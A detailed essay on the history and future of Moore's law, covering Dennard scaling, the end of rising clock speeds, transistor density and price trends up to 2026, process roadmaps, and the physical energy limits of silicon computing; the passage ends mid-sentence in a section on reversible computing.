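Moore's law began as an observation about manufacturing costs. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) explained that a simple circuit cost about the same to make and package however many components it held, so each added component lowered the cost per component. But each one also added a chance of a defect that could ruin the whole chip. Beyond a certain number of components, the yield (the share of chips that work) fell so fast that the cost per component rose again.

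A simple formula, which is not Moore's own, shows how this produces a cheapest size. Suppose every chip costs C to make, and a chip with n components works with probability e^(−n/m), where m is larger for a cleaner manufacturing process. The cost per component on a working chip is then

C/(n × e^(−n/m))

which is lowest when n equals m. With m at 50, the costs are as follows.

| Components on the chip | Yield | Cost per component, compared with the cheapest |
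|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 2.2 times |
| 50 | 37% | 1 |
| 100 | 14% | 1.4 times |
| 200 | 2% | 5 times |

If a cleaner process raises m to 1,000, the chip with the lowest cost per component has 1,000 components, and each costs a twentieth as much. Better yields therefore make chips larger and cheaper per component.

Moore recalled in his *1995 SPIE Speech* that the cheapest circuits of 1962 had about ten components. In 1965 they had about 50, and Moore expected them to have 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component. He forecast 65,000 for 1975 by assuming that the number would keep doubling every year. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he based this trend on only five data points, from 1959 to 1964.

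That is very little data for a ten-year forecast, but Moore also had engineering reasons. With transistors of the size already in production, 65,000 components would fit in a quarter of a square inch. He knew of no fundamental limit on yields and wrote that "only the engineering effort is needed".

The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings over the decade instead of the ten Moore forecast. Moore's example for 1975 was a memory chip that stored 16,384 bits. Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) places the chip at about 32,000 components on Moore's chart, half the forecast. Intel withdrew it within months, so it was probably not the cheapest design of its day either. An error of one doubling is still small for a forecast of a thousandfold increase.

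### Why Moore changed one year to two

Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, divided the growth since the first planar transistor of 1959 into three causes.

| Cause | Increase, 1959–1975 | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20-fold | 4.3 |
| Finer lines and spaces | 32-fold | 5.0 |
| Circuit and device cleverness | About 100-fold | 6.6 |
| All three multiplied | 64,000-fold | 16.0 |

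The cleverness he meant was mainly better use of the chip's surface. Designers gave less of it to wiring and to the gaps that isolate components. Mollick (2006) lists nearly the same causes but separates technical cleverness from technical innovation.

Moore calculated the contribution of cleverness by dividing the 65,000-fold increase that yearly doubling predicted by 640, the combined effect of the first two causes, which he had measured. Tuomi points out that no chip of 1975 had 65,000 components. With 32,000 components, cleverness would account for a factor of 50, and with 16,384, a factor of only 26. Moore probably overstated the contribution of cleverness, though even a factor of 26 is more than larger chips contributed.

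Moore thought this source was nearly exhausted. The memory chip had almost no wasted space, so better packing could add a factor of four at most. He saw no reason for the other two causes to slow down. Together they had produced a 640-fold increase in 16 years, or a doubling every 21 months. He suggested that by the end of the decade the total might double every two years.

He also expected chips with several million components within ten years. By the mid-1980s Intel had developed a one-megabit memory chip with about two million components, a transistor and a capacitor for each bit. His second forecast was roughly right too, and he reached it by asking what had caused the growth and which causes would last. Extending the old trend of yearly doubling would have given about 65 million components by 1985.

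### Why smaller transistors were better ones

Finer lines make room for more transistors, and Moore noted in 1965 that a smaller circuit could also run faster on the same power per unit of area. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out the rule for this effect in the kind of transistor that nearly all chips now use. In this device, a voltage on an electrode called the gate switches on a current in the silicon below.

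Divide every length in the transistor by k, including the thickness of the insulating layer under the gate. Divide the voltages by k too, and increase the concentration of added impurities in the silicon by the same factor. The electric field is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same, and the electrons move as fast as before. The other effects follow step by step:

- The area falls to 1/k², because length and width both shrink.
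- The current falls to 1/k. Since the voltage has fallen equally, the resistance (voltage divided by current) doesn't change.
- The capacitance, which determines how much charge a given voltage must move, is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness. It falls to (1/k²)/(1/k), or 1/k.
- The switching delay is proportional to resistance times capacitance, so it falls to 1/k.
- The power of each circuit is voltage times current, so it falls to 1/k².
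- Power per unit of area is (1/k²)/(1/k²), or 1. It doesn't change.

The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives 1.4 as the typical k for one generation of chips. Since 1.4 squared is about 2, each generation could fit twice as many transistors on a chip of the same size and run them 1.4 times as fast without making the chip hotter. The chip could then perform 2.8 times as many switching operations per second. At two years per generation, raw computing capacity would double every 16 months, compared with every 24 months for the transistor count.

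Dennard and colleagues tested the rule with k equal to 5. They made transistors with channels one micrometre long instead of five. After they rescaled voltage and current by five, the measured curves closely matched those of the larger devices. But they found that wires don't benefit in the same way, because a thinner wire has more resistance, so a signal takes as long to cross the shrunken wire as the original.

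Chipmakers never followed the rule exactly. According to the National Research Council, they kept the supply at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s because other parts of the system required it. *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) reports that over many generations the voltage had fallen only in proportion to the square root of the channel length. When the length halved, the voltage fell by 29 percent instead of 50, and at the speeds designers aimed for, power per unit of area doubled. Chips were therefore getting hotter long before heat prevented further increases in speed.

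### Why clock speeds stopped rising

A transistor that is switched off still lets a little current through. Below a threshold gate voltage, this leakage falls exponentially as the voltage drops, but how steeply it falls depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size. Lowering the threshold by a tenth of a volt increases leakage about tenfold on a hot chip, according to figures from Dennard, Cai and Kumar.

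In the 1974 experiment, the transistor's threshold voltage fell from 2 volts to 0.4. Another halving of the dimensions would have required a threshold of 0.2 volts and increased leakage a hundredfold. Keeping the threshold at 0.4 volts while lowering the supply voltage would have avoided the extra leakage, but the transistor would have switched more slowly.

The 1974 paper said that leakage would not scale. According to the forum discussion *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, Davari, Dennard and Shahidi explained the problem in more detail in a 1995 paper and expected it to remain manageable until 2004. That forecast was accurate. The 90-nanometre chips that arrived around then ran at 1 to 1.2 volts, and leakage had become a significant part of their total power. Dennard and colleagues calculated that lowering both voltages further would use more power for the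 same performance. The gate insulator had also become so thin that electrons tunnelled through it.

With the voltage fixed, each new generation of a circuit takes up half the area of the last and switches 1.4 times as fast, but it uses the same amount of power, so the power per unit of area doubles. Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, and the company cancelled a 4-gigahertz version the same year.

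Exponential growth in the clock speed of personal computers also ended. From 1981 to 2001, clock speed rose about 400-fold, doubling every 2.3 years. At that rate, it would have reached about 3,600 gigahertz by 2026, but the fastest processors for personal computers reach about 6 gigahertz, in short bursts.

Designers still had twice as many transistors in each generation, and they used them to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. Switching power is proportional to the clock frequency times the square of the voltage. A core running at 80 percent of its former voltage and frequency therefore uses 0.8³, or about 51 percent, of its former power. Two such cores use about as much power as the original and do up to 60 percent more work if the program can be divided between them.

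Dennard and colleagues estimated that, over two generations and with a slightly lower voltage, a chip could hold four times as many processors, each 32 percent faster, on the same total power. That is a 5.3-fold gain at best, compared with eightfold under the original rule, and much of it depends on dividing the work among the processors. This helps explain why improvement in the price-performance of ordinary processors slowed in 2005, as Coyle and Hampton found, while transistor counts kept growing.

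Transistor counts have kept rising in the two decades since Dennard scaling ended. This suggests that The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) goes too far in arguing that, without Dennard scaling, a chip with ever more transistors would eventually melt. Chipmakers kept adding transistors by holding the clock speed nearly constant, leaving parts of the chip idle and cooling it better, but they lost the faster switching that used to come with each shrink.

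### Tuomi's case that the law never held

Tuomi argues that nobody should worry about the end of Moore's law because it "never was valid". He mainly disputes the popular claim of doubling every 18 months, which different writers apply to the number of transistors, the power of a processor, the power of a computer or the amount of computing a dollar buys. Moore never gave that figure for components, and told an interviewer, "I said one year, and then two years."

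By Tuomi's figures, Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and its Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. Doubling every 18 months would have produced about 1.5 billion, 35 times the actual number. Growth was also irregular. The count doubled every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 processor of the mid-1980s, and every 54 months in the early Pentium families. The count then jumped as Intel moved memory onto the processor chip, and memory made up most of the Pentium 4's transistors.

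The same data fit the version Moore proposed in 1975 fairly well. Doubling every two years from 2,250 gives 52 million transistors in 2000, so the real chip was about 20 percent short, or less than eight months late after 29 years. Moore was describing the most complex chips of any kind, and processors caught up only by including memory, so the processor data are an imperfect test of his prediction, but they don't support the claim that the law was never valid.

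Kurzweil replied to Tuomi in 2003 that growth with a varying doubling time is still exponential growth. Strictly, exponential growth has a constant doubling time, but the reply is reasonable if it means that the doubling time varies around a stable average. It does in Intel's counts, where the average was 24.5 months over 29 years. The reply doesn't work as a general defence, though, because anything that grows without limit keeps doubling. A city that starts with 10,000 people and gains 10,000 a year grows linearly, yet its population doubles after one year, again after two more and again after another four.

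Tuomi's argument about prices contains an arithmetical error. He cites estimates that the price of a computer of given quality fell by 20 to 30 percent a year, and says this means halving every 45 or 32 months. Those are actually the times a price would take to double if it rose by 20 or 30 percent a year. By the same method, a fall of 32 percent a year would halve the price in 30 months. But a price that falls by 32 percent a year keeps 68 percent of its value each year, so it halves in ln 0.5/ln 0.68 = 1.8 years, or about 22 months.

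The error affects every halving time he gives for computer prices.

| Prices and period | Fall per year | Tuomi's halving time | Correct halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computers, 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| Desktop computers, 1989–1994 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| Desktop computers, 1994–1999 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |
| Personal computers, 1995–2000, another method | 17% | 53 months | 45 months |

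Tuomi concludes that prices did not halve every 18 months in any of these periods. He is right about the years before 1989, but with correct arithmetic, one estimate shows prices halving in less than 18 months in the late 1990s. The last two rows show how much the answer depends on the method. These estimates adjust for the value of a computer's features, so they show slower progress than Nordhaus's measure of calculations per dollar.

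### Three explanations of the steady pace

Dennard scaling explains why each shrink was worth paying for. A company that made smaller transistors improved its product in several ways at once, with few trade-offs. It doesn't explain why a generation took two years instead of one or five, because time doesn't appear in the equations. The trend could also continue only while physical conditions allowed it. When the voltage could no longer fall, the gains in clock speed ended within a few years. The 1974 paper contained a warning about this, but the trend line had shown no sign of it for decades.

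Shared planning could explain the timing. A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, chemicals and design software from different companies, and a supplier that is ready two years early has no one to sell to. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps that listed what each generation would require and when. The 2001 international edition extended to 2016, and Tuomi describes it as the consensus of a global group of experts. The roadmaps turned Moore's law into a schedule, which companies had a reason to keep because they expected their competitors and suppliers to keep it too.

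Tuomi rejects this account. He says the real trend was too irregular to be a law that companies had to follow, and that the 2001 roadmap was inconsistent because it defined Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months but used three years in its processor forecasts. He thinks new markets mattered more. Growth nearly stalled between 1965 and 1968 because companies couldn't find complex chips that would sell in large numbers, until calculators and computer memory provided that demand. Personal computers rescued the industry in the mid-1980s, and the web did so in the 1990s.

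Markets clearly mattered, but one of Tuomi's own examples supports the idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy. In the early 1960s Robert Noyce of Fairchild promised to sell chips for much less than they then cost to make, because he expected costs to fall. The low price created demand, and larger volumes helped bring the cost down. But Noyce made his promise before Moore's article and three decades before the roadmaps, so a published schedule can't have started the trend.

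The 2001 roadmap forecast clock speeds of nearly 7 gigahertz for 2007 and almost 29 for 2016, but physical limits kept the industry far below both. Shared targets probably made progress more regular. If so, the trend is smooth partly because companies coordinated, and it is weak evidence of what will happen when they stop planning together or the next step costs too much.

The third explanation is rising effort, which the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They calculated an effective number of researchers by dividing the total research spending of chipmakers and their equipment suppliers by the wages of highly skilled workers. That number rose 18-fold between the early 1970s and 2014. They assume that chip density kept growing by about 35 percent a year over the same period, doubling every two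 years.

Their model is simple:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If the growth rate stays constant while the number of researchers rises 18-fold, each researcher contributes an eighteenth as much to growth. Research productivity therefore fell by almost 7 percent a year, halving about every ten years. The exact figure is uncertain because large companies also research other products, so Bloom and his colleagues had to estimate how much of their research concerned chips.

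A modern researcher adds far more transistors to a chip than one in 1971 did, but the forecasts of Moravec and Kurzweil are based on the number of doublings, and each doubling now takes many more people. Kurzweil's equations for accelerating returns predict that an 18-fold increase in resources would greatly shorten the doubling time, but in practice it was just enough to keep the doubling time from getting longer.

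Factories have become more expensive too. Intel left the memory chip market in the mid-1980s, when it would have had to spend $400 million on new facilities for the next generation, and the factory it announced in Ireland in 2002 cost $2 billion. The most advanced factories of the 2020s cost around $20 billion. A newer factory also produces far more transistors, so the cost per transistor could keep falling, but only for a company that can sell enough chips to pay for the factory. About two dozen companies made leading-edge chips in the early 2000s, but only three did by the early 2020s.

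Bloom and his colleagues' result suggests that Moore's law is less a property of the technology than a return on research investment, which grew by about 7 percent a year. Anyone who extrapolates the trend is also predicting that this investment will keep growing. If research productivity keeps halving every ten years, maintaining the same pace for another thirty years would take eight times as many researchers, and with a constant number of researchers the doubling time would increase from two years to sixteen.

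## Whether Moore's law can continue

Chipmakers will keep paying for more research and costlier factories only if buyers gain something from another generation of chips. Asking whether Moore's law is dead can mean asking whether chips still fit more transistors into the same area, whether each transistor is still getting cheaper, or whether computers still do more useful work per dollar or per watt. In 2026 density is still rising, but much more slowly than Moore forecast. The price of a transistor has fallen little in a decade and may now be going up. AI chips have improved much faster than they would have from these two trends alone, mostly because of better design.

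### What "2 nm" means

Chipmakers name each manufacturing process after a length. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began mass production with its "2 nm" process, N2, in late 2025. A nanometre (nm) is a millionth of a millimetre, but no part of a "2 nm" transistor has to measure 2 nm.

Until the 1990s, the name of a chip manufacturing process, such as "3 nm", roughly matched the length of the transistor's gate. Each generation halved the transistor's area by shrinking its sides to about 0.7 of their former length, and the number in the name fell by the same factor. Companies kept reducing the number at that rate after the parts had stopped shrinking as fast. In TSMC's 3 nm process, neighbouring gates are at least 45 nm apart, according to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead*. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*,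 Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) divided the area of Nvidia's H100, a "4 nm" chip, by its 80 billion transistors, which gives each transistor a square about 100 nm on a side.

If the names "3 nm" and "2 nm" were measurements, going from one to the other would multiply density by (3/2)², or 2.25. TSMC's research page *Transistor Structure* gives a factor of a little over 1.15.

### Transistors per square millimetre

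Some published transistor densities are guesses. Writers often credit TSMC's 5 nm process with 171 million transistors per square millimetre, but Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* explains that this number came from multiplying the density of the 7 nm process by TSMC's claimed improvement. The company's figures for "chip density" also assume a particular mix of circuits, which AnandTech's *TSMC Unveils N2 Process Node* gives as 50 percent logic, 30 percent memory and 20 percent analog. Dividing a finished chip's transistor count by its area is safer. In the table, the counts come from the companies, and the areas of Apple's chips come from teardowns.

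| Chip | Year | Process name | Transistors | Area | Millions per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A10 | 2016 | 16 nm | 3.3 billion | 125 mm² | 26 |
| Apple A13 | 2019 | 7 nm | 8.5 billion | 98 mm² | 86 |
| Apple A17 Pro | 2023 | 3 nm | 19 billion | 104 mm² | 183 |
| Nvidia P100 | 2016 | 16 nm | 15.3 billion | 610 mm² | 25 |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | 54.2 billion | 826 mm² | 66 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 4 nm | 80 billion | 814 mm² | 98 |
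| Nvidia GB300 | 2025 | 4 nm | 208 billion | Two pieces, at most 858 mm² each | At least 121 |

The density of Apple's chips doubled every 1.8 years from 2016 to 2019 and every 3.7 years from 2019 to 2023. Nvidia's doubled every three years until 2022. Nvidia's GB300 uses nearly the same process as the H100 and may be only about a quarter denser.

Transistor counts have grown faster than density because chips have also become bigger. In Burg and Ausubel's data, chip area doubled every 8.3 years and density every 33 months, so the number of transistors on a chip doubled every 25 months. The largest chips are now close to 858 square millimetres, the most that a standard printing machine can expose at once, so a single chip can hardly get any bigger.

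Burg and Ausubel also found that growth in density had become roughly linear in the 2010s. The newer chips in the table fit this pattern fairly well. Apple's gained 20 million transistors per square millimetre a year between 2016 and 2019, and 24 million a year between 2019 and 2023. Nvidia's gained 12 million a year until 2022 and at least 7 million a year since. These are too few chips to establish the shape of the curve, but their density clearly didn't double every two years.

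On-chip memory has shrunk less than logic. Processors keep the data they use most often in static memory (SRAM), which usually takes six transistors per bit. When TSMC went from 5 nm to 3 nm, logic became 1.6 to 1.7 times as dense. Bits&Chips' *Going from N5 to N3, SRAM barely scaled at TSMC* reports that the memory cell shrank by only 5 percent, and not at all in the improved version of 3 nm.

| TSMC process | Mass production | Megabits of SRAM per mm² |
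|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | 2018 | 25 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 32 |
| 3 nm (N3E) | 2023 | About 34 |
| 2 nm (N2) | Late 2025 | 38 |
| A14 | Planned for 2028 | 48 |

SRAM density rose 19 percent from 5 nm to 2 nm, which took more than five years. At that rate, it would take over 20 years to double. Even that gain may be hard to repeat. LaPedus's *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* reports that the N2 cell still measures 0.021 square micrometres, and that TSMC made room by shrinking the circuits around the cells. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*, written before TSMC presented the details, gives a smaller cell of 0.0175 square micrometres. If LaPedus is right, a square millimetre completely covered in cells would hold 47.6 megabits, so TSMC's 48 megabits for A14 would require a smaller cell.

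When logic shrinks and memory does not, memory takes up a larger share of each new chip, and the chip's overall density improves less than the density of its logic. This matters for AI because AI processors use a great deal of on-chip memory.

### The price of a transistor

TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore* estimates that the cost of a transistor fell by 20 to 30 percent a year in the first decades of the industry. Zvi Or-Bach argued in 2014 that this decline had ended with the 28 nm process, which TSMC introduced around 2012. At an engineering conference in December 2023, Milind Shah of Google supported his claim with a chart of the cost of 100 million logic gates, which he described as "flat gen over gen" since 28 nm. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes the same data as showing a slight increase.

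Or-Bach has a commercial interest in this conclusion. He runs MonolithIC 3D, which develops ways to stack circuits, and stacking looks better if shrinking no longer saves money. Shah has less reason to exaggerate because he works for Google, a customer of the chipmakers, but he heads its chip packaging, which is one of the alternatives to shrinking.

Whether TSMC's newest process, the 2 nm N2, continues Moore's law by lowering the cost per transistor depends on a price the company doesn't publish. Chipmakers charge by the wafer, a disc of silicon that holds many chips. *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%* (Sims) repeats a Taiwanese newspaper's figure of $30,000 for a 2 nm wafer, while PhoneArena reports $22,000 to $24,000. A 3 nm wafer costs about $20,000, and N2 fits about 1.15 times as many transistors into the same area as the 3 nm process.

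| Price of a 2 nm wafer | Increase over 3 nm | Change in price per transistor |
|---|---|---|
| $22,000 | 10% | 4% cheaper |
| $24,000 | 20% | 4% dearer |
| $30,000 | 50% | 30% dearer |

The lower reported prices therefore fit Shah's flat line, while the higher one would mean transistors have become much more expensive. The consultancy Simon-Kucher assumes $30,000 per wafer and concludes that smaller transistors are no longer cheaper. HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* mentions up to $45,000 for A16, the next process. With TSMC's density gain of 7 to 10 percent, an increase from $30,000 to $45,000 would raise the price per transistor by almost another 40 percent.

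Over a longer period, the evidence that the price per transistor has stopped falling altogether is weaker. HWCooling puts the price of a wafer ten years ago at under $5,000 and that of a 3 nm wafer at $18,000 to $20,000, at least 3.6 times as much. Apple's phone chips became seven times as dense between 2016 and 2023, so Apple's price per transistor may have fallen by as much as half, or 9 percent a year. Even on this most favourable reading of the figures, the price fell far more slowly than it used to.

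These are all prices that customers pay, so they include TSMC's profit. A shortage can raise them even if production costs fall. According to 凤凰网's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026), a report from late November, the industry expects wafer prices to rise by as much as 20 percent in 2027.

### Performance per dollar and per watt

Even if transistors hardly get cheaper, a dollar can buy more computing because designers can get more arithmetic out of each transistor. The computing an average dollar buys in AI chips doubled every 1.7 years between 2023 and 2025. Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle, while a bare multiplier might need about 4,800. The rest of the chip stores data, moves it around, controls the work and handles other kinds of numbers, so there was a lot of room for better design.

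Smaller transistors still save power, which is a good reason to buy them even at a higher price. According to TSMC, a circuit running at constant speed used 30 percent less power at 5 nm than at 7 nm, 34 percent less at 3 nm than at 5 nm, and 25 to 30 percent less at 2 nm than at 3 nm. Together, these savings cut power to about a third in seven years, so efficiency doubled roughly every four and a half years.

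Whole processors have improved faster than that. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for the energy efficiency of GPUs on 32-bit numbers, and the difference is a rough measure of what design added. SemiWiki reports that TSMC claims a gain of more than 140-fold in energy-efficient computing from 28 nm to N2, which would be a doubling every two years. This is a seller's figure, and it probably includes design improvements too, since it is much higher than TSMC's own estimates for recent generations would suggest.

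The H100 and the GB300 are made with almost the same manufacturing process. By Nvidia's ratings, the GB300 does only 26 percent more 16-bit operations per joule than the H100, though it came out three years later. With 4-bit numbers, it does nearly four times as many operations per joule as the H100 does with 8-bit numbers, the shortest floating-point format the H100 supports.

Chip companies disagree in public about Moore's law, and each tends to take the side that suits its business. When reporters asked in 2022 about the high prices of Nvidia's new graphics cards, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Moore's law was dead. Within days this was denied by Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, which was spending heavily on factories and looking for outside customers. Appuals' *Transistor Prices Stagnate* notes that by the end of 2023 Gelsinger accepted that a doubling took about three years.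 Around the same time, Intel (2023) presented stacked transistors as an advance that "will extend Moore's Law". Huang was talking mainly about cost and Intel about density, so both could be right.

Engineers have often predicted the end of Moore's law too early. *Computing beyond Moore's Law* lists obstacles that the industry got around.

### How the next gains are supposed to come

The first change, the gate-all-around transistor, is already in production. In the fin-shaped transistors of the 2010s, the gate touches three sides of the channel that carries the current. In a gate-all-around transistor, the channel is a stack of thin silicon sheets, and the gate surrounds each one. The gate can then shut off the current more completely, so less leaks and designers can shorten the channel further. TSMC uses this design in its N2 process, and Intel in its 18A process.

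Next, chipmakers are moving the power wires to the back of the chip. On an ordinary chip, power and signal wires share the layers above the transistors, and voltage drops as current passes through many of those layers. Power from the back takes a shorter path and leaves more room for signal wires on the front. Intel's 18A process already does this. TSMC will start with A16, which is its N2 process with power from the back. 凤凰网 reports that A16 needs extra design work and helps mainly in large, power-hungry chips, so only AI companies want it so far. Nvidia is reportedly the first customer.

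The third change is finer printing. A chipmaker shines light through or off a pattern and focuses it on the silicon, and the lines come out blurred if they are too close together. The closest spacing is about

wavelength/(2 × NA)

where NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens or mirror collects. For the ultraviolet lasers of the 1990s and 2000s, with a wavelength of 193 nm and an NA of 1.4, this gives 69 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Present machines have an NA of 0.33, for a limit of 20 nm, and newer "high-NA" machines reach 0.55, for a limit of 12 nm. If every part of a chip shrank by that much, density would rise 2.8-fold.

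The wires on Intel's 22 nm chips were 80 nm apart, which this formula allows for the 193 nm lasers used to make them. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) cites the formula as a limit that engineers broke, because they used those lasers for processes called 45 nm to 22 nm, but these are only names. Intel passed the limit at 14 nm, with wires 52 nm apart, by splitting one pattern over several exposures, each of which adds to the cost. A high-NA machine costs $300 million to $400 million. Intel has bought some for its 14A process, but TSMC is in no hurry. DonanımHaber's *TSMC, 2029'a kadarki yol haritasını açıkladı* reports that Kevin Zhang, a TSMC executive, sees enough room for improvement in the present machines.

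Stacked transistors would come after that. Logic circuits use two complementary types of transistor, which now sit side by side. Putting one type on top of the other could at most halve a circuit's area, doubling density once, but connections to the lower transistor take up some of the space saved. Doubling density again would require more layers, which would be harder to cool.

Companies also join several chips in one package, as Nvidia does with the two halves of the GB300. This gets around the 858-square-millimetre limit and saves some money. If random defects leave only 37 percent of large chips working, 61 percent of chips half the size would work, which cuts the cost of working silicon by about 40 percent before packaging. Even perfect yields would cut the remaining cost by only about another 40 percent. Beyond that, a package with twice as many transistors needs twice as much silicon,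 so the price per transistor stays the same.

These are the latest dates that the companies have published.

| Process | Latest date | Claimed improvement |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC A16 | Mass production around the end of 2026, first products about a year later | 7–10% denser than N2 and 15–20% less power |
| TSMC A14 | Trial production 2027, mass production 2028 | 20–25% denser than N2 and 23% less power |
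| TSMC A13 | 2029 | 6% less area than A14 |
| TSMC A12 | 2029 | A14 with power from the back |
| Intel 14A | Trial production in the second half of 2027, mass production 2028 | 25–35% less power than 18A |
| Intel 10A and 7A | In development, no date | None published |

*TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production* (Chen, 2026) confirmed the A14 dates in July, and Hardwareluxx's *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund* adds that TSMC plans to stack whole A14 chips from 2029. Earlier in 2026, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, still expected mass production of 14A in 2029, according to Kundu's *Intel says 14A is on track for 2028 risk production*. Digital Trends' *Intel just pulled its 14A production schedule forward by a year* reports that he brought it forward by a year in July because defects and transistor performance looked better than 18A's had at the same stage. In 2022, the Belgian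 research centre imec, which tests new processes for the whole industry, presented a longer roadmap that put stacked transistors at about 2032 and ended with a process called A2 in 2036.

Under TSMC's plan, density is due to rise by about a third from N2 in late 2025 to A13 in 2029. At this slower pace, it would double roughly every nine years. The industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite also projected slow progress, with the spacing between gates shrinking only from 48 nm to 38 nm by 2037.

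### The least energy a calculation can use

Erasing information must release a minimum amount of heat, which Rolf Landauer of IBM worked out in 1961. This minimum follows from the definition of entropy, which is k ln n for a system equally likely to be in any of n states, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.

1. Before the computer erases a bit, the bit may be 0 or 1. That is two possible states, so its entropy is k ln 2.
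2. Afterwards the bit is 0 in either case. There is one possible state, and its entropy is k ln 1, or zero.
3. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
4. To raise the entropy of surroundings at temperature T by that amount, the computer must give off heat of at least kT ln 2.

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An experiment confirmed the principle in 2012, according to Markov.

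The GB300 does up to 15 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second on 1,400 watts, or 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation. That is 33 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit, so efficiency would have to double 25 times to reach the minimum. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, that would take 67 years.

But one operation needs more than one bit. Ho and colleagues estimate that even a very simple 4-bit multiplier has to switch about 30 transistors. If each erases a bit when it switches, the gap narrows to 20 doublings, or 54 years.

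### Why practical limits come sooner

A bit that stores only Landauer's minimum energy, kT ln 2, is useless because heat would keep flipping it at random. The chance that heat pushes a bit over an energy barrier E is roughly e^(−E/kT), which is one half at Landauer's minimum. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, the chip makes about 5 × 10²⁶ switches a year. For only one of those switches to fail, E must be about 61 kT, or nearly 90 times Landauer's minimum. Ho and colleagues likewise allow 10 to 100 times the minimum for reliability.

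Wires use even more energy. Each time a signal changes, the chip charges or discharges a wire, which takes about CV², where C is the wire's capacitance and V the voltage. A wire's capacitance per unit of length depends on its shape and insulation, not on its size, and Ho and colleagues find that it stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre from 2007 to 2022. They estimate that each transistor on the H100 comes with about 240 nm of wire. Charging that wire at 0.7 volts takes 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, more than 8,000 times Landauer's minimum. Markov reports that wires and the repeaters that boost their signals used 30 to 60 percent of the energy in large chips, and that between half and four-fifths of the gates in fast chips were repeaters.

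Lowering the voltage from 0.7 to 0.2 volts would cut the energy used per switch by a factor of 12, but leakage limits how low the voltage can go, and it stopped voltages from falling in the mid-2000s. At room temperature, the current through an ordinary transistor falls at best tenfold for every 0.06-volt drop. A swing of 0.2 volts can therefore make the "on" current about 2,000 times the "off" current, while the theoretical minimum of 0.036 volts gives a ratio of only 4. Markov puts the practical floor at about 0.2 volts, and Ho and colleagues allow for a range of 0.1 to 0.6.

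Ho and colleagues combine ranges for all these quantities in a simulation. Their central estimate for the best possible silicon processor is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the H100's efficiency, adjusted for the H100's longer numbers. This table applies each limit in turn to the GB300.

| Limit | Joules per 4-bit operation | Possible improvement | Doublings | Years at 2.7 per doubling |
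|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer, one bit | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 33 million-fold | 25 | 67 |
| Landauer, 30 bits | 8.6 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.1 million-fold | 20 | 54 |
| 30 reliable bits | 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 12,000-fold | 14 | 37 |
| Ho and colleagues' estimate | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 440-fold | 9 | 24 |

For 16-bit operations the last row would show a 160-fold improvement, or 20 years of progress. Silicon would therefore reach its practical limit in the second half of the 2040s. The standard deviation of the estimate is a factor of 5 either way, which moves the date by about six years. The estimate covers only digital silicon chips of the present kind, and progress would probably slow well before that limit. Markov cites calculations from pure physics that would give Moore's law another 150 or 600 years, but he considers these limits too loose to matter for practical computers.

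Electricity is still a small part of the cost of computing. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 costs $30,000 and that its power for five years costs about $3,000. But even if chips became free, computing would get only 11 times cheaper, and any further gain would have to come from energy efficiency.

Ho and colleagues' limit is a serious problem for Kurzweil's most distant hardware forecast, in which $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second around 2049. At that limit, such a machine would draw about 21 gigawatts and use $2 million worth of electricity an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. A machine with the 10¹⁶ calculations per second that he assigns to one brain would need only 2 watts. The limit therefore allows cheap machines with the raw speed of one brain, but a household could not afford to run one with the speed of ten billion.

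### What reversible computing would change

Landauer's minimum applies only to erasing information. A circuit that keeps enough information to run each step backward never has to erase any, so in principle it can use arbitrarily little energy. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil discusses this kind of computing as a way past the energy limit.

An electronic version would recover the charge from a wire instead of turning it all into heat. If the voltage changes suddenly, the circuit loses about half of CV². If it changes gradually over a time t, the loss is about

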